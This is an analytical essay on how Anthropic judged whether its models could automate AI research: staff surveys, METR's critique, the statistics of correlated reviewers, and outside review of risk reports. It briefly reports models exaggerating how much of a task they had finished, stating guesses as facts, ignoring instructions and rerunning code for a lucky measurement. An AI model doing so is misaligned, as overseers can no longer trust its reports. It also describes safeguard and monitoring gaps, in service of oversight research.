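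Colleagues also have social reasons to agree. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they exchanged opinions anonymously than when they could see one another. At a company, a reviewer may also be contradicting someone who decides on her promotion. The Zurich results may understate how much colleagues converge, because they came from anonymous strangers with no reason to please anyone.

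Some experts at an AI lab had ties to each other before they worked there. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes overlapping communities interested in AI's existential risks and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Their members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and the communities spread and develop ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also observed that these communities rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that there is a risk of everyone coming to think alike.

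Two reviewers can pick up the same mistaken belief before they join the company, through shared schooling or years of reading the same forums. A reviewer at another organisation may have read those forums too.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors into AI safety, which they associate with control and catastrophic risks, and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. A safety team that recruits through its members' co-authors will therefore seldom find people from AI ethics, who may notice different problems.

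The collaboration network also has hubs. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors rather than from the division between the fields. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, hubs like these made votes more correlated. But co-authorship is a much weaker sign of influence than a copied vote, and co-authors often disagree.

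None of this research measures judgements inside a company. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community's culture, and Roytburg and Miller count joint conference papers, so they miss the technical reports in which companies publish much of their safety work. Neither study tests whether two colleagues who share an office or a co-author tend to be wrong about the same models. The experiments do measure errors, but the participants were strangers who had about a minute to think about questions with known answers. It seems very likely that social ties correlate the errors of reviewers at one lab, but these studies are not enough to estimate the size of the correlation.

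A company could measure how much its reviewers defer to senior staff. After the first round of private judgements, it could show all reviewers the same argument about a model, but tell a randomly chosen half that it came from a senior researcher. If both halves change their minds equally often, the argument itself is probably persuading them. If the reviewers who were told the source change their minds much more often, they are deferring to the researcher, and the company should count their agreement with her as little more than one opinion unless her record on similar questions justifies the trust.

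## Two staff surveys at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic asked some of its researchers and engineers whether a new model could replace a junior colleague, and published what they thought. The February survey was about Claude Opus 4.6, and the April survey was about Claude Mythos Preview. The respondents used these models in their own work, so they knew far more about the question than the volunteers in the experiments on social influence did. METR, an outside non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, obtained the questions from the February survey and reviewed how Anthropic had used the answers.

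### Tests that had become too easy

When Opus 4.6 came out, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model was still below this threshold. A model that fails them lacks skills a junior researcher needs, but one that passes may still lack others.

By early 2026 the models were passing. These are some of the scores that Anthropic published for both models, with the level it set for each task and its estimate of how long an expert would need to reach that level:

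| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Level (expert time) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up low-level chip code | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Writing a compiler for a new language (complex tests passed) | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |
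| Small research projects (score) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 (no estimate) |

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that the results no longer separate a model below the threshold from one above it. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests were saturated and that its determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It described its case as weaker than for any previous model.

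The question was hard because staff had to guess how much more of the model's ability would become usable in the next three months. With Anthropic's usual scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, Opus 4.6 made the chip code 190 times faster. With an experimental scaffold, the same model made it 427 times faster, so the usual scaffold had left some of its ability unused.

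### Eleven, three and two

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50 per cent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less are also worse at judging it. Mixing the two groups was sensible because people who do different work are less likely to be misled by the same experience.

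Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought it was possible already.

Anthropic then directly contacted only the last five. It had reason to suspect a misunderstanding, because several had given other answers that fitted badly with a "yes". For example, some thought the model was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help, or reported that it made them only slightly more productive. According to the system card, all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarised the outcome in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

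Even the first answers would probably not have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. The company had set no cut-off in advance, but it expected a model past the threshold to get many positive answers from most parts of the company. Crossing the threshold would also have changed little in practice. The policy would have required a security standard that Anthropic already met and a written argument that the risks from misalignment were acceptable, which Anthropic had chosen to write for Opus 4.6 anyway.

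The survey mattered more in the risk report, where it was one of the main grounds for the stronger claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### METR's objections

In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with that claim but found that the risk report's evidence didn't establish it. METR thought the survey alone showed little about the level of risk.

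One serious problem was the list of possible answers. The most sceptical was that a replacement was unlikely within three months, which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. Assuming that the three who answered "likely" meant 60 per cent and the two who answered "already" meant 90, the average estimate would be 23 per cent if the eleven who chose the most sceptical answer meant 1 per cent, and 50 per cent if they meant 40.

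Adding respondents cannot fix this, because the jury theorem is about whether a majority picks the right side of a threshold. Suppose the true chance was 30 per cent. A panel of a thousand excellent judges would correctly agree that it was below 50 per cent, but 30 per cent is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent", or letting people write any percentage.

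METR also objected to the wording, though it considered this a minor issue. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its opening said that staff answers were a main input on ruling that level in or out. The heading of the table containing the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Employees could easily infer which answer the company expected. Because all 16 read the same heading, it could be a common cause of errors in their answers.

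METR considered the selective follow-up another minor issue. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic gave METR only summaries of the five conversations, and METR saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

One-sided checking can distort a result even without pressure. Suppose four of 16 employees think a model meets the threshold and twelve don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong answer. Three of the four and three of the twelve then answer "yes", for a total of six. If the company talks only to those six, it finds the three who misread the question and corrects the count to three. The true number is four, but the company misses the fourth employee, who misread the question and ticked "no".

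Anthropic could have avoided this by checking all 16 sets of answers for contradictions. Someone who ticked "unlikely" but thought the model could run a week-long project alone would have been as worth talking to as the five. Anthropic's account of the survey doesn't mention such a check.

METR's review of the correspondence also found a factual error. One of the five gave no direct answer to the question after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but that doesn't make the answer a "no". METR's post introducing the review (METR, 2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

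METR's original review treats the miscount as a significant issue. The updated version leaves it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. The update also drops a smaller complaint that Anthropic had asked staff about "modest" improvements in scaffolding but omitted the word when it reported the result. Without that word, readers might think the staff had ruled out more than they had.

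The remaining disagreements did not depend on the quality of the survey. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically before it replaces researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it.

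### What the answers would be worth as votes

The jury theorem gives a rough idea of how much the follow-up could matter. Suppose that both answers were equally likely beforehand, and compare independent judges who are right 70 per cent of the time with the panel that shared its test results, whose members were right 69.5 per cent of the time. The probability that the larger side is right, in per cent, is:

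| Result | Independent errors | Shared tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 to 5, the first answers | 99.4 | 93 |
| 11 to 0, if the five are left out | over 99.9 | 82 |
| 15 to 0, after the follow-up | over 99.9 | 77 |

If the errors are independent, each step makes the verdict more certain. But when the tests are shared, the first answers are the strongest evidence and the tidied result is the weakest, just as a 9 to 0 vote was weaker evidence than a 7 to 2 vote.

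These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how reliable Anthropic's staff were. A decision-maker who has seen both rounds should use both, and if the five misunderstood the question, their first answers contain little information about Opus 4.6. The shared-test model also leaves out easy cases, and Opus 4.6 may have been one. Anthropic did not start from even odds either. If it had thought beforehand that Opus 4.6 was 90 per cent likely to be below the threshold, the 77 per cent would become 97 per cent.

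The calculation is more useful as a warning about how to report a survey. Readers can weigh the disagreement if the result is reported as "eleven to five, then fifteen to none after we spoke to the five", whereas "none of the participants" hides it. The system card gives the full split in its detailed account of the survey, but Anthropic's shorter summaries, like the one in the risk report, leave it out.

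METR reached its conclusion mostly from other evidence. By the time it finished, its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't carry out research by itself in important fields, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any of them. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient on their own. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the risk report.

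Evidence from outside Anthropic has different weaknesses from the survey. Thousands of users with their own projects don't work for Anthropic and didn't answer its questionnaire, and some of them would have had strong reasons to announce that the model could replace a researcher. However, this evidence didn't exist on launch day.

METR's agreement also doesn't show that the survey was reliable. Staff who answered "no" about every model would have been right about Opus 4.6 too. Judging how informative a "no" is would require knowing how often the same people would say "no" about a model that had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model had.

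### Eighteen answers about a stronger model

Anthropic ran the survey again two months later for Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws. One of 18 respondents thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding.

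This time Anthropic didn't contact anyone afterwards. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had in February. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what the five would have said, and it assumes that only the positive answers needed clarifying. Leaving the numbers unchanged was still an improvement, because readers could see the disagreement and judge it for themselves.

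The first answers were similar in the two surveys. In February, five of 16 people gave a positive answer of some kind. In April, five of 18 did, although Mythos Preview was much more capable by Anthropic's own measurements. The number who thought the model was already a replacement fell from two to one. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, and the wording and probably some of the respondents had changed. But if the answers had mainly tracked the models' ability, the share would probably have risen. People may have raised their standard for what counts as replacing a colleague as they got used to better models.

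The survey also no longer matched the threshold in Anthropic's new policy, which was whether models could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress. A model could replace every junior researcher without being able to replace the senior ones, so a "yes" in the survey wouldn't have meant that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. A "no" didn't rule that out either, since a model might speed up research without replacing anyone.

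In the end Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy. Based on conversations with employees and on watching research at the company, the officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company called this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was hard for others to inspect.

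A single judge who listens to everyone can make a better decision than a vote would, because she can ask for reasons and give more weight to the one engineer who has tested the model on a hard project. But the decision then depends on her judgment, and if she has misunderstood the model, having eighteen people assess it separately no longer helps. Her decision is also harder for outsiders to check than a vote count, because they can't repeat her conversations.

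### A fourfold gain in productivity

The April system card also reports technical staff's estimates of how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The estimates varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. In February, estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 per cent more output, with a median of 100 per cent, or a doubling.

Anthropic took the fourfold figure seriously but argued that it didn't mean research was moving four times as fast. Progress also depends on computing power, because promising ideas need large experiments. The company estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, and that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity alone would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

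Anthropic doesn't publish the formula behind this. If progress grows as productivity raised to a constant power, and doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the power is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30 per cent. With a power of 0.5, a fourfold gain would double progress. So the conclusion depends at least as much on the assumed power as on whether the staff judged their own productivity correctly.

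Other parts of the argument also relied on what staff remembered. Anthropic's models had improved faster than the previous trend, and to find out whether AI had caused this, the company interviewed the people behind the improvements. They said they had made them without much help from AI. They were the best witnesses available, but researchers may underrate a tool's part in their own discoveries. The company also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but it was either smaller than people had first thought or different in kind.

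Anthropic again followed up on only one side, the positive claims, but this time it acknowledged that doing so introduced some selection bias. The follow-up would have missed any important contribution by the model that everybody credited to a person.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's review appeared a month after the Mythos Preview card. It concerned the earlier model, but one of its objections applies at least as strongly to the fourfold figure. METR doubts that people accurately estimate how AI affects their work. It bases this doubt on a randomised trial it published in July 2025.

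In that trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

Economics experts who weren't taking part in METR's study forecast that AI would save 39 per cent of the time, and machine learning experts forecast 38 per cent. So three groups with different training, including the one that had just done the work, all erred in the same direction.

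Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose that each developer's estimate of the time saved is off by the same 39 percentage points, the gap between the 20 per cent they believed they had saved and the 19 per cent they had lost, plus an individual error of typically 40 points. Averaging 16 such estimates reduces the individual part to about 10 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 4, but the shared 39 points remain. The wide range of answers at Anthropic suggests that people didn't simply copy one another, but their answers could still all be too high.

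The developers in the trial thought they had saved 20 per cent of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19 per cent longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, an estimated fourfold gain would be an actual gain of 2.7 times.

There is no strong reason to expect the same factor, though. The trial used tools from early 2025, and its participants worked on large, mature projects where they were already very fast. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up experiment pointed towards a speed-up, but it considered the result unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the experiment, and others held back tasks they weren't willing to do unaided, probably often the ones where AI would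 have helped most. The newer data therefore probably understate the benefit, and they don't show whether developers have become better at judging it.

The direction of the error also matters for safety. If Anthropic's staff think AI helps them more than it does, they will overstate how close a model is to replacing them, so their "no" is stronger evidence than it looks. The fourfold figure would also be too high, so Anthropic's conclusion about the pace of progress would be more secure.

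But people can overestimate what a model does for them today and still underestimate what it could do with better tools. The February survey asked for the second kind of judgement, and METR was especially doubtful about it when people had spent little time with the model. The jump from 190 to 427 times in the chip-code task suggests how large such an underestimate could be.

### The case for asking people who use the model every day

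Anthropic had good reasons to survey its staff. Automated tests require tasks that are well defined and easy to check, which are the tasks models do best. But much of a researcher's work is choosing what to try, noticing that a result looks wrong and deciding when to stop. In February the company wrote that measuring a model's effect on actual research might be cheaper and ultimately more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks.

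The staff's comments support this. Respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough raw ability for an entry-level job, and with some help it sometimes did a week's work in under a day. But it had poor taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to change a plan when it learned something new, and the saturated tests had not shown these weaknesses.

The Mythos Preview card gives examples. While writing a tutorial, the model made four factual errors that its user had to catch, and it still made mistakes after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. It also gave two confident, contradictory answers about how Anthropic's own software interface works, when a quick trial would have settled the question. In another case, it ran about 160 extra experiments on a piece of code, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. A competent junior researcher would seldom do these things,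 and a test that only scores the final result could easily miss them.

Daily use also has an advantage under the jury theorems, because engineers who try a model on sixteen different projects each gather some evidence of their own, much as the nine reviewers did when they split into groups with separate tests. If an engineer in infrastructure and a researcher on another team both find that the model can't run a project alone, their agreement is stronger evidence than two people reading the same score.

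Some common causes remain, however. All the staff used the same company's tools, so a weakness in them would make the model look weaker to everybody. The February risk report notes that some of the use it covered involved versions earlier than the final one, which could have the same effect. Colleagues also swap stories about a model's failures, and a memorable story can shape the opinions of people who never saw the failure. Anthropic used Claude to search internal reports for the examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes and to summarise them, although people then checked the results.

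How well staff can judge a model also depends on the question. Someone who has worked with a model for a month can judge very well whether it can do her job now, but she knows much less about what it could do in three months with tools that nobody has built. A survey might work better if it asked about the two separately. The forecasts would also have to be specific enough to score later, such as the share of a fixed list of junior tasks that the model will complete without help by a given date. Anthropic's original forecasts came due in May 2026, but by then the company had a stronger model and would have had little reason to spend three months building better tools for Opus 4.6 to find out who had been right.

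### From surveys to daily use and solved problems

Anthropic's more recent system cards put less weight on counting survey answers. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't list a staff survey among its published reasons for concluding that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic also stopped running the saturated tests. As with Mythos Preview, the main reason for the conclusion was that Anthropic had used the model extensively in its own research and engineering, and the model didn't seem close to replacing the people who do that work.

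The card describes the weaknesses staff saw but quotes no examples. Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished, and ignored important instructions. Anthropic considered these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models.

Two kinds of measurement support the judgement. The first is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Mythos 5.1 was above the index's old trend by about the same margin as other recent models. The second kind tracks the pace of research inside Anthropic, which saw no sustained doubling of that pace that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic keeps many of these research measures secret, and warns that they lag behind events and could miss a very recent acceleration.

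The most useful addition is a test called CoBench, because it has an answer key. Anthropic gives the model a technical problem that its engineers have already solved, along with a copy of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before the solution. The model must find the cause, and another model grades its answer against the engineers' answer. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. That threshold is a judgement, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job.

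CoBench scores have already conflicted with staff impressions. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's impression from daily use was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggested that the score might be an artefact, possibly because the newer model ran shorter investigations. That is plausible, but it means Anthropic leaned towards the impression over the score, and nobody has published how accurate such impressions are.

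Before running CoBench on a new model, Anthropic could ask employees who have been using the model to predict, privately and in writing, which problems it will solve. Comparing their predictions with the results would show how competent each employee is on this kind of question and how correlated their errors are. A few dozen problems and sixteen volunteers would be enough for a first estimate.

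## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: more inside readers or outside reviewers

Checking predictions against results works only for questions that eventually get a clear answer. In 2026 Anthropic got a clear answer about one of its own safety assessments. Its February risk report had overlooked about 50,000 people who could use its models without the usual filters against biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report, which came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July.

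### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's blocking classifiers are filters that check conversations and are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company first deployed models with them in May 2025. But according to The Next Web, until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Contractors generated around 133 million exchanges in that time, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

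The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no review mechanism received the conversations. Someone had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the problem later. The Next Web does not explain what led Anthropic to do so. An outside tip in April 2026 was about a different fault on the same platforms, which a few contractors had exploited to use models outside their assigned work.

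Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic technical training. Anthropic writes in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job, most easily as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to get harmful answers out of a model.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, about 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

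That is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teamers, because even with 30 clean transcripts, up to about 9 per cent of the 378 could have problems, at 95 per cent confidence. The company says an attacker would most likely have been in red-teaming, and nobody read what Sonnet 5 did not mark.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that long exchanges are more dangerous, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on a single step, which one answer could solve.

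The gap also led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk its models posed in February, from the "very low" it published at the time to "low". It adds that the discovery makes other unknown gaps of the same kind more likely. This is sound because faults in one company's safeguards have common causes too. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with a 10 per cent chance of a gap in any given safeguard, or careless, with a 50 per cent chance. The chance of a gap in a safeguard nobody has checked is then 30 per cent. Finding a gap in another of its safeguards raises that chance to 43 per cent.

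The August report contains other examples. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing. Anthropic also found more than once that a model's private reasoning was still influencing its training scores after the company believed it had fixed almost all such leaks.

### Why more assessors could not have outvoted it

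A conclusion about risk usually rests on premises that the assessors take as given. The probability that the conclusion is right is

P(premise true) × P(right, if it is true) + P(premise false) × P(right, if it is false).

Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the filters cover everyone who matters, and that the conclusion "very low risk" would be right half the time if they don't. Careful assessors who all assume that the filters cover everyone who matters can check one another's reasoning until they are certain that the conclusion follows. They would then be right 97.5 per cent of the time, and increasing their number from nine to nine hundred would not reduce the remaining 2.5 per cent chance of error.

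The assessors' votes can't reduce it because they are the same whether the premise is true or false. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is one, so the votes carry no information about the premise. This would hold even if the assessors' mistakes in reasoning were perfectly independent. A decision-maker would see no warning in the vote split either, because nobody had voted on whether contractors' traffic went through the filters.

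An outside reviewer can share a false premise as easily as an inside reader can. METR's review of the February report covered the section on automated research, while the gap concerned biological weapons. METR raised good objections to the staff survey, but they were unrelated to the flag in the software that handled contractors' conversations.

### Two hundred readers

Two provisions in Anthropic's policy might expose such faults. Under the first, Anthropic shares the final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. The policy links this sharing to the redactions in particular. Employees who have read the full report can object if the public version omits something important.

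As a jury, 200 colleagues who read the same document would be worth little more than a couple of dozen. But they don't need a majority to be useful, because one person who knows about a fault is enough. If a share *q* of employees know about it, the probability that *n* randomly chosen readers include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1 per cent of the staff have the relevant knowledge, a panel of nine has a 9 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 200 has an 87 per cent chance. Most panels gain much less in accuracy from adding members.

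The reader must also notice that the report is wrong and tell someone. If one in five would do both, the probability for 200 readers falls from 87 to 33 per cent. Some faults are known to very few people. If five of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees know about a fault, 200 random readers will include at least one of them about 18 per cent of the time.

Sometimes nobody knows about a fault, but two people each know half of it. This could have happened with the contractors' traffic. An engineer might know that the flag turns off the filters, while a colleague who manages the vendors knows that their traffic carries the flag. Suppose 5 per cent of the staff know each fact, independently. Two hundred readers almost certainly include someone who knows the first and someone who knows the second, but the probability that at least one reader knows both is only 39 per cent. Otherwise, they can find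 the fault only by talking to each other. Discussion makes votes more correlated, but that hardly matters here, because the readers are looking for a fact rather than voting on a verdict.

The company could do better by choosing readers for what they know. It could list every system the argument relies on, such as the classifiers, the logs and the vendors' screening, and ask someone who runs each one to confirm what the report assumes about it. A dozen such readers might well find more errors than 200 who happen to have the right clearance.

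The timing is a weakness because the rule covers the final report, which staff may receive after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic also promises to collect internal feedback on the draft but sets no minimum number of readers for it.

Staff who find a problem have some protection. They can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to impose agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Since February 2026, employees have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. But an honest mistake in a risk report may not be a violation, so it is less clear where staff should report one.

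Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that the company will correct it. Mythos 5, for example, reviewed the draft's part on misalignment. The model could search internal records and combine facts that no single employee had. It judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail. It then published the report with the review included.

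### What the trust can require

Under the second provision, in effect since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic proposes the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out. The Next Web lists such a review first among the things that would settle the open questions about the report, and thezvi wants the trust to request one next time at the latest.

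Without a request, the policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic doesn't believe that any of its models has crossed that threshold.

A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report, and the public may have been using the models for months. So the reviewer doesn't vote on a launch, but she can influence later decisions. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust do theirs.

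Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the law adds little to it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to engage external evaluators.

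### One outside vote among nine

Suppose a company gave an outsider one of the nine seats on the review panel from the earlier worked example. In that example, the shared tests are sound nine times in ten. An employee is right with probability 0.75 when the tests are sound and 0.2 when they are misleading.

The outsider's vote changes the result only when the eight employees split four to four, which happens in 8.2 per cent of cases. That falls to 4.6 per cent when the tests mislead, which is when the company most needs her. Even an outsider who was never wrong would raise the panel's accuracy only from 85.8 to 88.1 per cent.

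A fallible outsider could lower the panel's accuracy. If she has her own evidence and is right 65 per cent of the time, whether or not the company's tests are sound, the panel is right 85.2 per cent of the time. She would have to be right about 72 per cent of the time for the panel to do as well as it did with the employee she replaced, although employees average only 69.5 per cent. This is because the ninth vote matters only when the other eight split evenly. In those cases the tests are usually sound, and employees are right more often than their average when the tests are sound.

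The same outsider is far more useful if she can object. Nine employees who decide by majority approve 14.2 per cent of dangerous models. If a model also needs her approval, that figure falls to 5.0 per cent, but the share of safe models rejected rises from 14.2 to 44.2 per cent. Requiring seven approvals from the nine employees, without her, is worse on both counts, because it lets through 7.5 per cent of dangerous models and rejects 45.9 per cent of safe ones. If her objection led to a further test instead of a rejection, the company could also avoid rejecting many safe models.

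She could also publish a separate opinion and leave the decision to others. After a unanimous vote of the nine employees, the verdict is right with probability 83.4 per cent, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A tenth person's opinion changes this as follows, in per cent:

| Tenth reviewer | If she agrees | If she disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee who read the same tests | 82.5 | 86.3 |
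| Outsider who read the same tests | 81.5 | 88.3 |
| Outsider with her own evidence, right 55% of the time | 86.0 | 80.5 |
| Outsider with her own evidence, right 65% of the time | 90.3 | 73.0 |

The outsider in the second row is right with probability 0.7 when the tests are sound and 0.2 when they mislead. Although nobody employs her, her agreement is no stronger evidence than an employee's. In the first two rows, a dissent even makes the verdict more credible, because more people remain unconvinced when the tests are sound than when they mislead.

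An outsider who has her own evidence but is barely more accurate than a coin flip tells the decision-maker more by agreeing than another employee would. How much competence a company should give up for independence therefore depends on the outsider's role. She must be about as good as the people she joins to improve their majority vote, but if she publishes a separate opinion, she only has to be right more often than wrong and make her mistakes on different cases.

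A separate test of the contractors' traffic would have been better than any opinion. Anyone with a contractor's account could probably have found the gap in an afternoon by asking questions that the classifiers should have blocked. Red-teamers were already asking such questions, but they may have assumed that the classifiers let them through because their job required it.

Outsiders have found other weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards this way. According to thezvi, a METR staff member who tested the system for monitoring the company's own use of its models found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic's insiders were better informed but had still missed these. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute was also much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding ways around the biological filters.

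### How independent outsiders are

Most outside reviewers depend on the company for their evidence. METR's review of the February report used non-public material from Anthropic, some of it supplied for an earlier review, and METR probably couldn't have done the work without it. But a company can't supply information it lacks, or warn reviewers about a gap it hasn't noticed. In early 2026, a reviewer who asked for the safety logs of contractors' conversations would have found none, and might have concluded that there were no problems to find.

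An outsider's comments can also change the document under review. In a pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal stress-testing team all the text it withheld from the public, asked both to comment on the redactions, and edited the report after their reviews. This probably improved the report, but it makes the reviewers partly responsible for the final text, and readers can't tell how good the first version was. METR (2026) avoided this problem by publishing two reviews of the February report, one of the version it received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first review.

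Confidentiality also limits what reviewers can say. Under the current policy, they may not reveal trade secrets or matters of national security, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A reviewer whose objection depends on a secret can say that she disagrees but perhaps not why, so readers have to trust her. She must, however, state whether any of the redactions matter to her disagreements.

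The trust may ask for a private review instead of a public one. A private review can still help the trust, but the public learns nothing from it and may not know that it took place. The same problem would arise if a company could veto publication, because it could commission three reviews and release only the favourable ones. If each of the three reviewers is independently right 65 per cent of the time, a dangerous model will get at least one favourable review 73 per cent of the time. If the company had to announce every review before it began, readers could tell how many had been withheld.

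Financial ties are easier to regulate, and the policy partly does so. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The financial rule was simpler to apply before Anthropic listed its shares in November, since an ordinary investment fund may now hold a few of them.

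The policy gives, as an example of unsuitable reviewers, teams that rely "entirely" on repeat business from Anthropic and similar companies for both their income and their standing. A team that got 80 per cent of its income from AI companies could pass. Pham-Kanter found weak evidence of a pattern among doctors on drug committees that suggests it would be safer for that income to come from several competitors than from Anthropic alone. However, all of the companies might prefer a lenient reviewer.

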